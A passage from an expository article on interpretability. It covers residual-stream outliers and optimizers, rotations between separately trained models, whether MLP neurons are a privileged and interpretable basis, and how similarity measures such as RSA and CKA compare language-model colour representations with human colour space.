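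The Muon model still had two other sources of special axes. Its normalisation layers had a separate gain for each coordinate, and Adam trained its embedding matrix, as is common with Muon. Park and colleagues replaced the separate gains with a single one and added a learned matrix after the embedding to spread any large values across coordinates. Either change alone reduced the excess kurtosis, but only to 67 or more. With both, it was 0.04, and it stayed near zero when they extended training to a trillion tokens. Using Muon for the embedding as well was no substitute, since the excess kurtosis still reached 361 in one such run.

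The Adam explanation therefore needs some qualification. The outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and also when Park and colleagues kept the gains but mostly removed Adam. Several parts of training can favour the axes, and leaving one of them in place seems to be enough to produce outliers.

The optimizer also matters much less after the main training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for fine-tuning already trained models on eight tasks. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. A likely reason is that the outliers have already formed when fine-tuning begins.

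### Extreme coordinates and what they do

Elhage and colleagues' rotated runs give a reason to doubt that an extreme coordinate must represent something, because a network can work just as well without outliers in its stream. A particular outlier could still have a function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, investigated this possibility in the last layer of eight models.

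Pythia-12B has 36 outlier coordinates out of 5,120, counting only those with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting these 36 to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while setting 36 random coordinates to zero made almost no difference. When only the outliers were kept, the model predicted just 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, and nearly a third of its predictions were "the". In this model the outliers raise the scores of common words, and the other coordinates have to outweigh them whenever a rarer word is right.

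In OPT-13B, by contrast, setting the four outlier coordinates to zero lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%, even though they are the most extreme in any of the eight models. They are 29 standard deviations above the average size, compared with about 10 in Pythia-12B. Macocco and colleagues found that the four coordinates' contributions to the favoured token's score almost exactly cancel. So the size of a coordinate is a poor guide to whether it affects the model's predictions, and one has to remove it to find out.

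Even where the outliers do matter, their effect depends on their directions, whether or not those directions lie along axes. If we merged the gains into the weights and rotated Pythia-12B, its 36 outlier directions would spread across all 5,120 coordinates and none of the coordinates would stand out. Removing those directions would reduce accuracy by exactly as much as before. We can learn something about how the model was trained from the fact that they lie along axes. And a part that makes common words more likely need not represent how common they are.

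### Separately trained models

We make rotated copies of a model on purpose, but models that start from different random weights might also end up with rotated versions of one another's streams. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine separately trained versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 stream coordinates. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one of them. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of feature directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of them. Its score is the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

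The dictionary's average scores on the other models ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the place in the network. In the later layers all the scores were negative. McCann then fitted one rotation for each pair of models at each place and applied it to the second model's activations. The same dictionary scored between 0.85 and 0.99 after this rotation.

The fitting method is called orthogonal Procrustes. We run the same text through both models and collect their activations in two matrices, A and B, whose matching rows come from the same token in the text. After subtracting each column's average, we look for the rotation or reflection R that minimizes the sum of squared differences between BR and A. Since R does not change the size of B, this also maximizes the overlap between BR and A. We can find R in a single calculation by factoring BᵀA into UΣVᵀ, as Muon does with a gradient, and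 setting R = UVᵀ.

The rotation depends on how the rows are paired. Both models have read the same tokens, so the researcher knows in advance which state of one goes with which state of the other. If we shuffled the rows of B, the formula would still return a rotation, but it would be useless. When Sweeney shuffled the tokens in a similar matching experiment, about half the coordinates came out with flipped signs, as expected by chance. A good Procrustes fit is therefore evidence that two models arrange their responses to the same inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the arrangement alone reveals what each state stands for, because the shared inputs supplied the correspondence.

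The high scores after rotation also overstate how well individual features match. In a related test on a tiny transformer that checks brackets, McCann fed the dictionary random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations, and it scored between 0.94 and 0.98. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well without any of its features matching. A stricter test checks whether a given feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it. Rotation accounts for a good part of the difference between the models, but far from all of it.

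The rotations were as far from the identity as a random rotation would be, and no closer to a permutation of the axes than expected by chance. This is consistent with each run learning its own axes, although an average over 512 coordinates could hide a few outlier coordinates that do match across runs.

McCann's result comes from one study of small models, and McCann leaves open whether it holds for models with 10 billion weights or more. Sweeney found a less clear-cut result in two somewhat larger models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs. On text not used for fitting, a rotation explained 15% of the variation in the activations, while a linear map that could also stretch explained 47%. The best reordering with sign flips did worse than guessing the average. The two models are therefore not even approximately rotated copies of each other.

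A model's training history is a good guide to whether steering vectors and other tools made for it will work in another model. McCann took three steering vectors from one Pythia model and added them unchanged to the others, where they disturbed the output between 1.8 and 10 times as much as in the original. McCann recommends rotating such vectors first, but did not report testing this. Rotation is rarely needed between models fine-tuned from the same parent. When Sweeney compared such models with their parents, between 96% and 100% of the coordinates still matched the parent's coordinate with the same number, and a sentiment vector from the general version of Qwen2.5-1.5B worked in the mathematical version without adjustment.

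## What a privileged basis settles in the 2026 debate over neurons

Between its attention layers, a transformer has small networks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), each with one hidden layer of neurons. Unlike the residual stream, this hidden layer has axes that the architecture picks out, one for each neuron. In 2026 several groups argued that these neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. Their results are good evidence about which parts of a network to study, but weaker evidence about what those parts represent.

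### The symmetries of a gated MLP

Many current language models, including Llama, use a gated MLP, in which every neuron has two vectors of incoming weights. If x is the vector that the MLP reads from the stream, its hidden state is

h = SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x).

The symbol ⊙ means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to z for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. The MLP then adds W_d h to the stream. Write g and u for one neuron's entries in W_g x and W_u x, and w for its column of W_d. That neuron contributes

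SiLU(g) · u · w.

The neuron's activation is SiLU(g) · u, and its gate is open when g is positive.

We usually can't rotate h the way we rotated the stream. Replacing W_d by W_dRᵀ preserves the output only if the layer produces Rh instead of h. If R turns two neurons by 45 degrees, one of the new coordinates is (SiLU(g₁)u₁ + SiLU(g₂)u₂)/√2. Each neuron computes one product, SiLU(g)u, and in general no choice of incoming weights makes that product equal to this sum. Rotation works in special cases, such as when the two neurons have identical gate weights, because SiLU(g) is then a common factor. Otherwise each new neuron has to be a multiple of one old neuron, so we can only renumber and rescale the neurons.

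*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves that we can renumber the neurons without changing the layer's output by reordering the rows of W_g and W_u and the columns of W_d together. We can also rescale a neuron by multiplying its row of W_u by a number and dividing its column of W_d by the same number. Li and Shen point out that any number except zero works. Unlike with a ReLU neuron, the number can be negative, because u is a plain factor in the product and no nonlinear function acts on it.

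For example, let g = 2 and u = 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.28 and the neuron adds 5.28w to the stream. If we reverse the signs in the neuron's row of W_u and its column of W_d, the activation becomes −5.28 and the output vector becomes −w, so the neuron still adds 5.28w. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation its two poles. Because of this symmetry, which pole is called positive is a convention.

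By contrast, *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that rescaling the gate weights alone changes the function. In the example, doubling g more than doubles SiLU(g), from 1.76 to 3.93, and reversing the sign of g gives −0.24. So whether the gate is open is a real fact about the neuron, unlike the sign of its activation.

This matters when researchers look for the texts that activate a neuron. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) sort activations by the signs of both g and u. They examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector raises the score of the word "again". In 67.7% of cases g was positive and u negative, and the next word in the strongest of these was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17.34% of cases g and u were both negative, and in the strongest of these "again" was a plausible next word, for instance after "once". The product of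 two negative numbers is positive, so the neuron was making "again" more likely. If we flipped this neuron's signs, the same cases would have a positive u and a negative activation, but the gate would still be closed and the neuron would still favour "again".

### Three senses of "privileged"

Researchers use "privileged basis" in two senses. Arora and colleagues use it for axes that the architecture singles out, such as the neurons of an MLP. Training can also privilege a basis, as when Adam and other parts of the training process produce outlier coordinates in the residual stream. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) uses both senses when it describes the stream as having no privileged basis but being weakly privileged in practice.

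Finally, a basis may be privileged because its directions are easy to interpret. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses "semantically privileged basis" to mean directions that correspond to recognisable concepts.

A basis can be privileged in one of these senses but not in another. An MLP with random weights has a neuron basis that we cannot rotate, but none of its neurons has a recognisable role. The architecture gives us a reason to examine neurons first, but only experiments can show whether they are interpretable.

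### The case against neurons

Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers proposed an explanation called superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

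Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, A, B and C, which produce the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (1, 1) could come from C or from A and B together. If features are rarely active, A and B will almost never occur together, and later layers can safely treat (1, 1) as C. The first neuron is active for both A and C, so studying it alone would be misleading. This is why many researchers trained sparse autoencoders to find the combinations of neurons that represent features.

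Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including features that are at right angles to one another but do not lie along the neurons. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would make both neurons polysemantic even though there are as many neurons as features. In both examples the neurons remain a privileged basis in the architectural sense, because we still can't rotate them without changing the function.

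### Small circuits and readable neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether a few neurons can account for a model's behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how much more likely it was to continue with "are" than "is". They ranked the model's internal units by their influence on this difference, kept the top ones as a circuit, and set all the others to their average values. Keeping only a good circuit preserves the difference, and removing the circuit eliminates it.

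Circuits made of MLP activations, the values in h, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, the values in W_d h. With an improved way of ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores, about as good as sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that activations do better because they have a privileged basis and outputs do not. That is plausible, but a layer of this model also has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, which might explain some of the difference. Rotating the activations at random and looking for circuits in the rotated coordinates would be a cleaner test.

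They also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons with a large influence, they picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

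Nick Cammarata made the broader claim, that most neurons are readable, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Flipping a neuron's signs only exchanges its two poles, so these percentages don't depend on the sign convention, but they do depend on the minimum activation strength counted and on what counts as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly for voyages in general and steam engines.

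According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's objection and Cammarata's percentages could both be right, since someone can know the main job of every part in a machine without knowing how the machine works.

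In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more measurements from Goodfire, this time on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's error by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents describe each neuron in writing. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

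If "weakest" refers to raw activation, the ranking depends on how the neurons are scaled. The central finding does not, because a small set of neurons that is enough on some token is also enough on that token in every rescaled copy of the model.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this sparsity holds in other models. It covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each must keep on every token for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons nevertheless rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many. It rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and by a factor of 1.4 in Granite.

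The reply also notes that Tigges and colleagues did not alter a shared expert that processes every token. If we count its neurons too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

These results make it less likely that anyone could read through a whole computation neuron by neuron, but they don't show that single neurons are hard to interpret. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with one clear job. The reply mentions plans for a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

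### How much superposition remains

Avrahamy and colleagues hold that most neurons mix several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for nearby directions that strongly affect a small set of words. It repeats the search, excluding the words it has already found, and so splits the vector into parts called channels. ROTATE rotates only a single vector and does not adjust any other weights to compensate, so the rotation is not a symmetry of the network.

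They applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They had a language model write texts matching each channel's description and checked whether these activated the neuron more than other texts did. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17–25% for a random baseline. Removing one channel could stop a neuron from responding to one kind of text while leaving its other responses intact. This is better evidence that a neuron has several functions than a varied list of texts that activate it, because it shows that the functions can be separated.

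Some of the disagreement is about how to count a neuron's jobs. Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job expands into related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". ROTATE might split such a neuron into several channels where Cammarata would see one main job. But Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

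Superposition may also be common in one part of a network and rare in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference between features. On this view, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream even if neurons are the better units inside an MLP.

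### One neuron and two Johns

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute, whereas part of the case for polysemantic neurons came from looking only at what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so it can have a consistent effect even when very different inputs activate it. In a companion article, Shone and Dunlap compare a neuron to a steering vector that the context switches on. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

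Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative. If SiLU(g) is 2 and u is −3, the neuron adds −6w, and −w points towards "John". If we reversed the signs of w and of the incoming weights for u, the neuron would add the same vector with a positive activation. We could also renumber the neuron. But we can't mix it with other neurons, so every equivalent version of the MLP contains it.

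We still don't know exactly what the neuron represents. It could be the token "John", a piece of text that the model can output, or the name, which also has other spellings and a Spanish form, Juan. It could also be people called John, but then the neuron would misrepresent the password cracker, which is a program. Under the other two readings, both uses are correct.

The evidence that the neuron adds "John" doesn't distinguish between the three readings. Shone and Dunlap interpret output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026. It estimates how a small change to the stream affects the model's present and future outputs, averaged over many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the top tokens describe what an activation disposes the model to say. On all three readings, this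 neuron disposes the model to say "John".

Other experiments could test whether the neuron represents the token "John" or the name. We could ask in Spanish who wrote the fourth Gospel. If the neuron were active and silencing it made "Juan" less likely, it would represent more than the English token. We could also use a rare surname that the model writes as "John" followed by a second token. If the neuron represents the token, it should make "John" more likely there, even though nobody in the text has that name.

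To test whether the neuron represents the name or the person, we could ask the model which animal traditionally symbolises the author of the fourth Gospel. To answer "eagle", the model has to use information about the man without writing his name. If silencing the neuron made "eagle" less likely, that would be evidence that the neuron represents the person. *MicroLens* (2026) suggests a related experiment, because it distinguishes edits that change the model's output at one token from edits that change the information passed to later tokens. A neuron that represents a person should probably affect how the model handles later references to him.

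The neuron's position makes the token reading the most likely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct numbers its 32 layers from 0 to 31, so only three come after this one, and the model has little room left to use the information for anything except choosing a word. But if the neuron is active only where the token, the name and a person's being called John all occur together, the experiments may not distinguish between them. We would then have to ask which of them explains why training produced the neuron, and that question might not have a single answer either.

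### Several contents or one unsettled content

A polysemantic neuron can have definite contents. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. If it stands for Colorado in some texts and for tornadoes in others, it has two definite contents. We can test this by checking whether different parts of the network drive the two uses or, as Avrahamy and colleagues did, by trying to remove one use and keep the other.

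With the "John" neuron, the uncertainty is instead about whether it represents the token, the name or the person in a single use, such as the answer about the Gospel. Splitting the neuron into channels would not settle this, because a channel for "John" would leave the same three candidates. A polysemantic neuron can have this uncertainty too. In the neuron for "Colorado" and tornadoes, "Colorado" could mean either the state or its name.

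It can be hard to tell whether a neuron has one content or several. Researchers had counted two for the neuron that responds to cats and cars, but according to the news report, Cammarata now thinks that it responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. If so, it has only one content. Testing the neuron on pictures of V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars would provide good evidence, without changing the neuron or its axes.

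### A labelled output neuron

Hidden neurons allow some renumbering and rescaling, but the output neurons of an image classifier allow neither if we count its list of scores as its behaviour. If one output neuron is labelled "cow" and another "horse", swapping them changes the function, and so does doubling a score or reversing its sign.

Now suppose that every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, and no other animal did. The "cow" neuron could have learned to respond to cows or to grass. We can find out by testing it on a cow on a beach and on an empty meadow. Say it gives the cow a low score and the meadow a high one. One could conclude that the neuron represents grass and is right both times. But since its designers trained it to recognise cows and its users rely on it for that, one could also conclude that it represents cows and got both photographs wrong.

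More photographs would not settle this, because the two accounts describe the same response to every picture but differ on which responses are errors. The label supports the second account if content depends on what a system is for, but is irrelevant if content depends only on what the neuron responds to. So even a completely fixed basis is compatible with different accounts of what the neuron represents.

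### What fixed axes settle

The neuron basis identifies units that are the same in every equivalent version of an MLP, apart from special cases such as neurons with identical gates. Deleting the "John" neuron has the same effect on the output whatever its index, sign or scale. The effect of deleting the first coordinate of the residual stream depends on the choice of basis, because a rotation can put something else there. Counting the neurons active on a token is also meaningful, whereas the same count for the stream would be arbitrary, since rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives two non-zero coordinates instead of one.

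Comparisons between neurons make sense if they don't depend on the remaining conventions. Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between how often a neuron's gate is open and the cosine of the angle between its incoming weights for u and its output vector. This comparison is legitimate because flipping the neuron reverses both vectors and leaves the angle unchanged. The angle between the gate weights and the output vector would be a poor choice, because a flip reverses only the output vector.

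These facts help us find out what a neuron represents, because we can use them to work out which experiments are about the same neuron. They don't settle whether the neuron represents a name or a person, or which of its responses are mistakes.

### Content without privileged axes

The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, but that doesn't show that its contents are indefinite. The directions for France and Japan had definite roles in a particular model even though a rotation could move them, and a larger subspace of the stream can have such a role too.

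*MicroLens* provides evidence of such a role. When a question mentions a city, one can read the city's state or country from the stream at the city's token as early as layer 7. Replacing it there with another state or country can redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. By the position where the model gives its answer, it no longer uses this information. The experiment therefore shows both what the information does and where in the text it matters, without requiring the stream's coordinates to be special.

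A stream that has no fixed axes can be harder to read. The logit lens, an older tool, applies the model's final output matrix to earlier layers and often fails in the middle of the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports one explanation, that those layers use rotated coordinates. However, Shone and Dunlap found that moving a neuron's output to another layer usually preserves its meaning, so the layers seem to share more of their coordinates than that explanation suggests. In either case, the lens's failure is a problem for the person reading the stream rather than for later layers, which read it with their own weights.

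Without a privileged basis, there may be no single right way to divide a representation into parts. Suppose two dimensions of the stream carry a city's position on a map. We could describe them as north–south and east–west, or use two diagonals, and the model might give us no reason to prefer either. There would then be no definite answer to which single feature the first dimension represents. But each point in the plane could still stand for one particular place, whichever axes we used.

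## Comparing colour words in language models with colours

Rotating the residual stream moves every state but keeps the distances between them the same. Researchers therefore don't need to choose axes before checking whether a model keeps the words for similar colours close together. If it does, that may not be enough to show that the model represents the colours.

### The 2021 experiment

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. They took colour names from a survey with 51 naming judgements for each of 330 colour chips, and kept the 18 most common, from "red" and "blue" to "turquoise" and "maroon". They placed each name in the colour space CIELAB, at the average position of the chips that people had given that name. CIELAB has one axis for lightness,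 one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distances in it roughly match how different two colours look to people.

To get one activation vector for each colour name, Abdou and colleagues put each name into the same 366 sentences, such as "the red skirt is there", and averaged the model's resulting activations. They then applied representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each of the 153 pairs that can be made from the 18 names, RSA computes how similar the two activation vectors are and how similar the two colours are, then correlates the two lists of similarities. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

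BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. The averages over all layers were 0.19 and 0.16. A τ of 0.24 means the two lists agree on about 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The match is weak but real, since the correlations were no longer significant when the team shuffled the colours among the names.

The match is also not specific to language models. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and simple statistics about which words occur within three places of each colour name scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models match colour space markedly better than such methods. Their RSA scores give little support for a marked advantage over fastText, especially as they could pick the best of BERT's many layers.

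### Why rotation does not change the scores

If R is a rotation or reflection, the distance between two rotated states is

|Rx − Ry| = |R(x − y)| = |x − y|.

RSA with ordinary distances uses only the distances between activations, so every rotated copy of a model gets the same score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the table of distances as abstracting from the roles of individual neurons.

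Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common alternative that uses dot products. Put the activations for n words in a matrix X with one row per word, and the coordinates of the n colours in a matrix Y in the same order. Subtract each column's average, and let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is the dot product of the activations for words i and j. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

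where each sum runs over all pairs i, j. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 when K and L are proportional. Since K and L are both n by n, it doesn't matter that an activation may have a thousand coordinates and a colour only three. Rotating every activation turns X into XRᵀ, and K becomes XRᵀRXᵀ, which is XXᵀ again. Doubling every activation multiplies K by 4, and the 4 cancels.

Suppose a model's states for "red", "blue" and "orange" are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). A quarter turn gives (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, 0), and the CKA between the two sets is 1. Now leave the points where they are and swap two of the words, so that "blue" goes with (0, 1) and "orange" with (3, 0). After we subtract the averages and multiply by 9 to clear the fractions, K and the swapped version L are

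K = [10, −17, 7; −17, 37, −20; 7, −20, 13]

L = [10, 7, −17; 7, 13, −20; −17, −20, 37],

with semicolons between the rows. The sum of the products K_ij L_ij is 1,386, and the sum of squares is 3,114 for both matrices. The score is therefore 1,386/3,114, or about 0.45. RSA with Kendall's τ falls from 1 to 1/3.

The three points form the same triangle in both cases. The score fell because we changed which corner goes with which word, and CKA takes that pairing as an input. In the colour studies, the experimenter supplies the pairing by matching the activation for "red" with the colour red.

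Swapping the words doesn't always lower the score. If the three points were (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a reflection would exchange the second and third points and leave the triangle unchanged. The swap would then be an automorphism, and CKA would be 1 with either pairing.

### What other measures ignore

Similarity measures differ in which changes to the activations leave the score the same.

| Changes that leave the score the same | Measures |
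|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for directions in the two spaces along which the items' positions correlate best; the fit of an unrestricted linear map from the activations to the target |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Linear CKA; RSA with ordinary distances; what remains after fitting the best rotation, as between separately trained models, if both sets first get the same overall size |
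| Renumbering | Pairing off single neurons and comparing their activations (with correlation, also positive rescaling of each neuron) |

Dividing the first coordinate by 3 turns our original triangle into (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). CKA between the two triangles is 0.85, but CCA still gives a perfect score. It also does so after the swap of "blue" and "orange", because a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. With few words and many coordinates, a perfect fit of this kind is no evidence that a model arranges colour words like the colours themselves.

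This matters for the second method that Abdou and colleagues used, a linear map from activations to colours, which seems to show a much stronger match than RSA. They gave each of the 330 chips an activation vector by averaging the vectors of the names people used for it, weighted by how many people used each name. They then used a regression to predict the chip's three CIELAB coordinates from this vector. Their score was the variance explained on chips left out of the fitting, minus the variance explained when they shuffled the chips' colours. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78.

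But a chip that most people call "green" and a few call "blue" has a vector made mostly of the one for "green", with a little of the one for "blue". As long as none of the 18 name vectors is a combination of the others, a linear map can recover these proportions from the chip's vector, and the proportions are a good guide to its colour. If we swapped the vectors for "red" and "blue", another linear map would do just as well, apart from the effect of a penalty in the regression. So the score mostly measures how well people's naming predicts colours, and it is unsurprising that fastText scored 0.72 and the simple word statistics between 0.70 and 0.72. Shuffling the chips' colours doesn't reveal this, because it also breaks the link between the colours and the names people chose. Giving each name a random vector would have been a better control.

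Small choices can also move a method to another row of the table. For RSA, Abdou and colleagues compared activation vectors by Pearson correlation, which first subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates. Like LayerNorm, this treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from other directions. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5, but rotating them to (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6 changes it to 0. With about a thousand coordinates the effect is usually small, but their RSA scores still depend on the axes. Their linear map does too, because the penalty sums the absolute values of the map's entries, which change when we rotate the activations.

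### Rotating activations and rotating colours

The fact that CKA ignores rotation doesn't show that a model's colour content is fixed only up to rotation. A pencil's length is also unaffected by rotation, but the pencil still points in a particular direction. If the choice of measure settled the question, the content of the same activations would be fixed only up to an invertible linear map for a researcher who ran CCA, and only up to renumbering for one who paired off neurons. But what the network represents doesn't depend on which measure a researcher chooses.

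Every rotated copy of a model, with its weights adjusted to match, gets the same score as the original. It also has the same content, because the assignment of content to states rotates with the states.

A better argument comes from rotating the colours and leaving the activations alone. If we rotate CIELAB a quarter turn about its lightness axis, red moves roughly to where yellow was, yellow to green, green to blue and blue to red. The distances between colours stay the same, so RSA and CKA give the same scores. If distances are all that count, the state for "red" could just as well stand for yellow, provided the colours assigned to all the other states shift too. This is target indeterminacy, because the weights and activations are fixed and two assignments fit equally well.

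How many of these rotations can be ruled out depends on which colours are compared. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. A half turn would move a bright yellow to the position of an equally light and vivid blue, but no such blue exists. The full range of colours is asymmetric enough to rule out many of the rotations, though a comparison limited to a few evenly spaced hues might not rule out any.

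### Matching colours without their names

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested whether the shape alone is enough to recover the pairing. They used 93 colours and averaged similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same ratings, giving each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.77, GPT-3.5's at 0.62, and distances in CIELAB at 0.71.

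They then discarded the labels. If D and D′ are the two tables of dissimilarities, their method looks for weights Γ_ik, which say how strongly colour i in one table goes with colour k in the other, that minimise

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

over all i, j, k and l. A good solution sends pairs of similar colours to pairs that are about equally similar. They ran the search 500 times, chose the best solution without looking at the labels, and only then checked how many colours had found their own counterpart. For GPT-4, 91.4% had. The figure was 11.8% for GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for CIELAB distances, against 1.1% by chance.

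The structure of the human ratings is therefore irregular enough to identify nearly every colour, and GPT-4's ratings share it. This lets us rule out a reshuffling of the 93 colours without relying on the experimenter's pairing. Something other than colours might still have the same structure. The results are also about GPT-4's answers, not its activations.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee that individual colours can be matched correctly. In the CIELAB comparison, the correlation was 0.71, but the method matched almost no colours correctly. GPT-4's ratings also had a correlation of 0.67 with those of people with red-green colour blindness, but the method matched no more colours than chance. An overall correlation can come from coarse agreement, such as reds being unlike greens, even when the individual shades are in the wrong places.

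### Newer language models

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) again used activations, from six models with 2 to 9 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It used about 8,500 plain descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and about 21,000 more fanciful ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six. Its version of CKA replaces the dot products with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two items and σ is the typical distance. Rotation and uniform scaling still don't change the result.

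The match with CIELAB was weak, with scores between 0 and 0.2 on these descriptions. It was best in the first few layers and about 80% lower by the last layer. English descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", scored 0.07 to 0.10.

The scores also depend on the number of items. When Loyola and colleagues drew samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layer in each of five models scored between 0.20 and 0.26. In three of these models, the best layer was layer 0, the embedding, which gives each token a fixed vector, much as fastText does for each word.

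The models nevertheless have a good deal of information about colour. A linear probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The probe needs only one direction that separates the two groups, whereas CKA compares all the distances, and most of the distance between two descriptions may have nothing to do with colour. Loyola and colleagues say that the layers that best match CIELAB also do best on colour tasks, but the evidence is thin, since only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they computed were significant and the average strength was 0.38.

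They also compared languages within each model. The arrangements of colours in two languages matched with a score of 0.56 to 0.71 at the embedding and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Since these scores are higher than those for CIELAB, they conclude that the models have learned how languages name colours and not how colours look. That may be right, but agreement between languages is only weak evidence. Speakers of different languages see much the same colours, so we would expect their colour words to form similar patterns whichever of the two the models had learned.

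None of the models in these studies has a near-perfect score, but even a score of 0.95 would not prove that a model's states for colour words represent colour. It would show that the states, paired with colours by their names, have nearly the same pattern of distances as the colours, and anything else with that pattern would score just as high.

### Churchland's proposal and its critics

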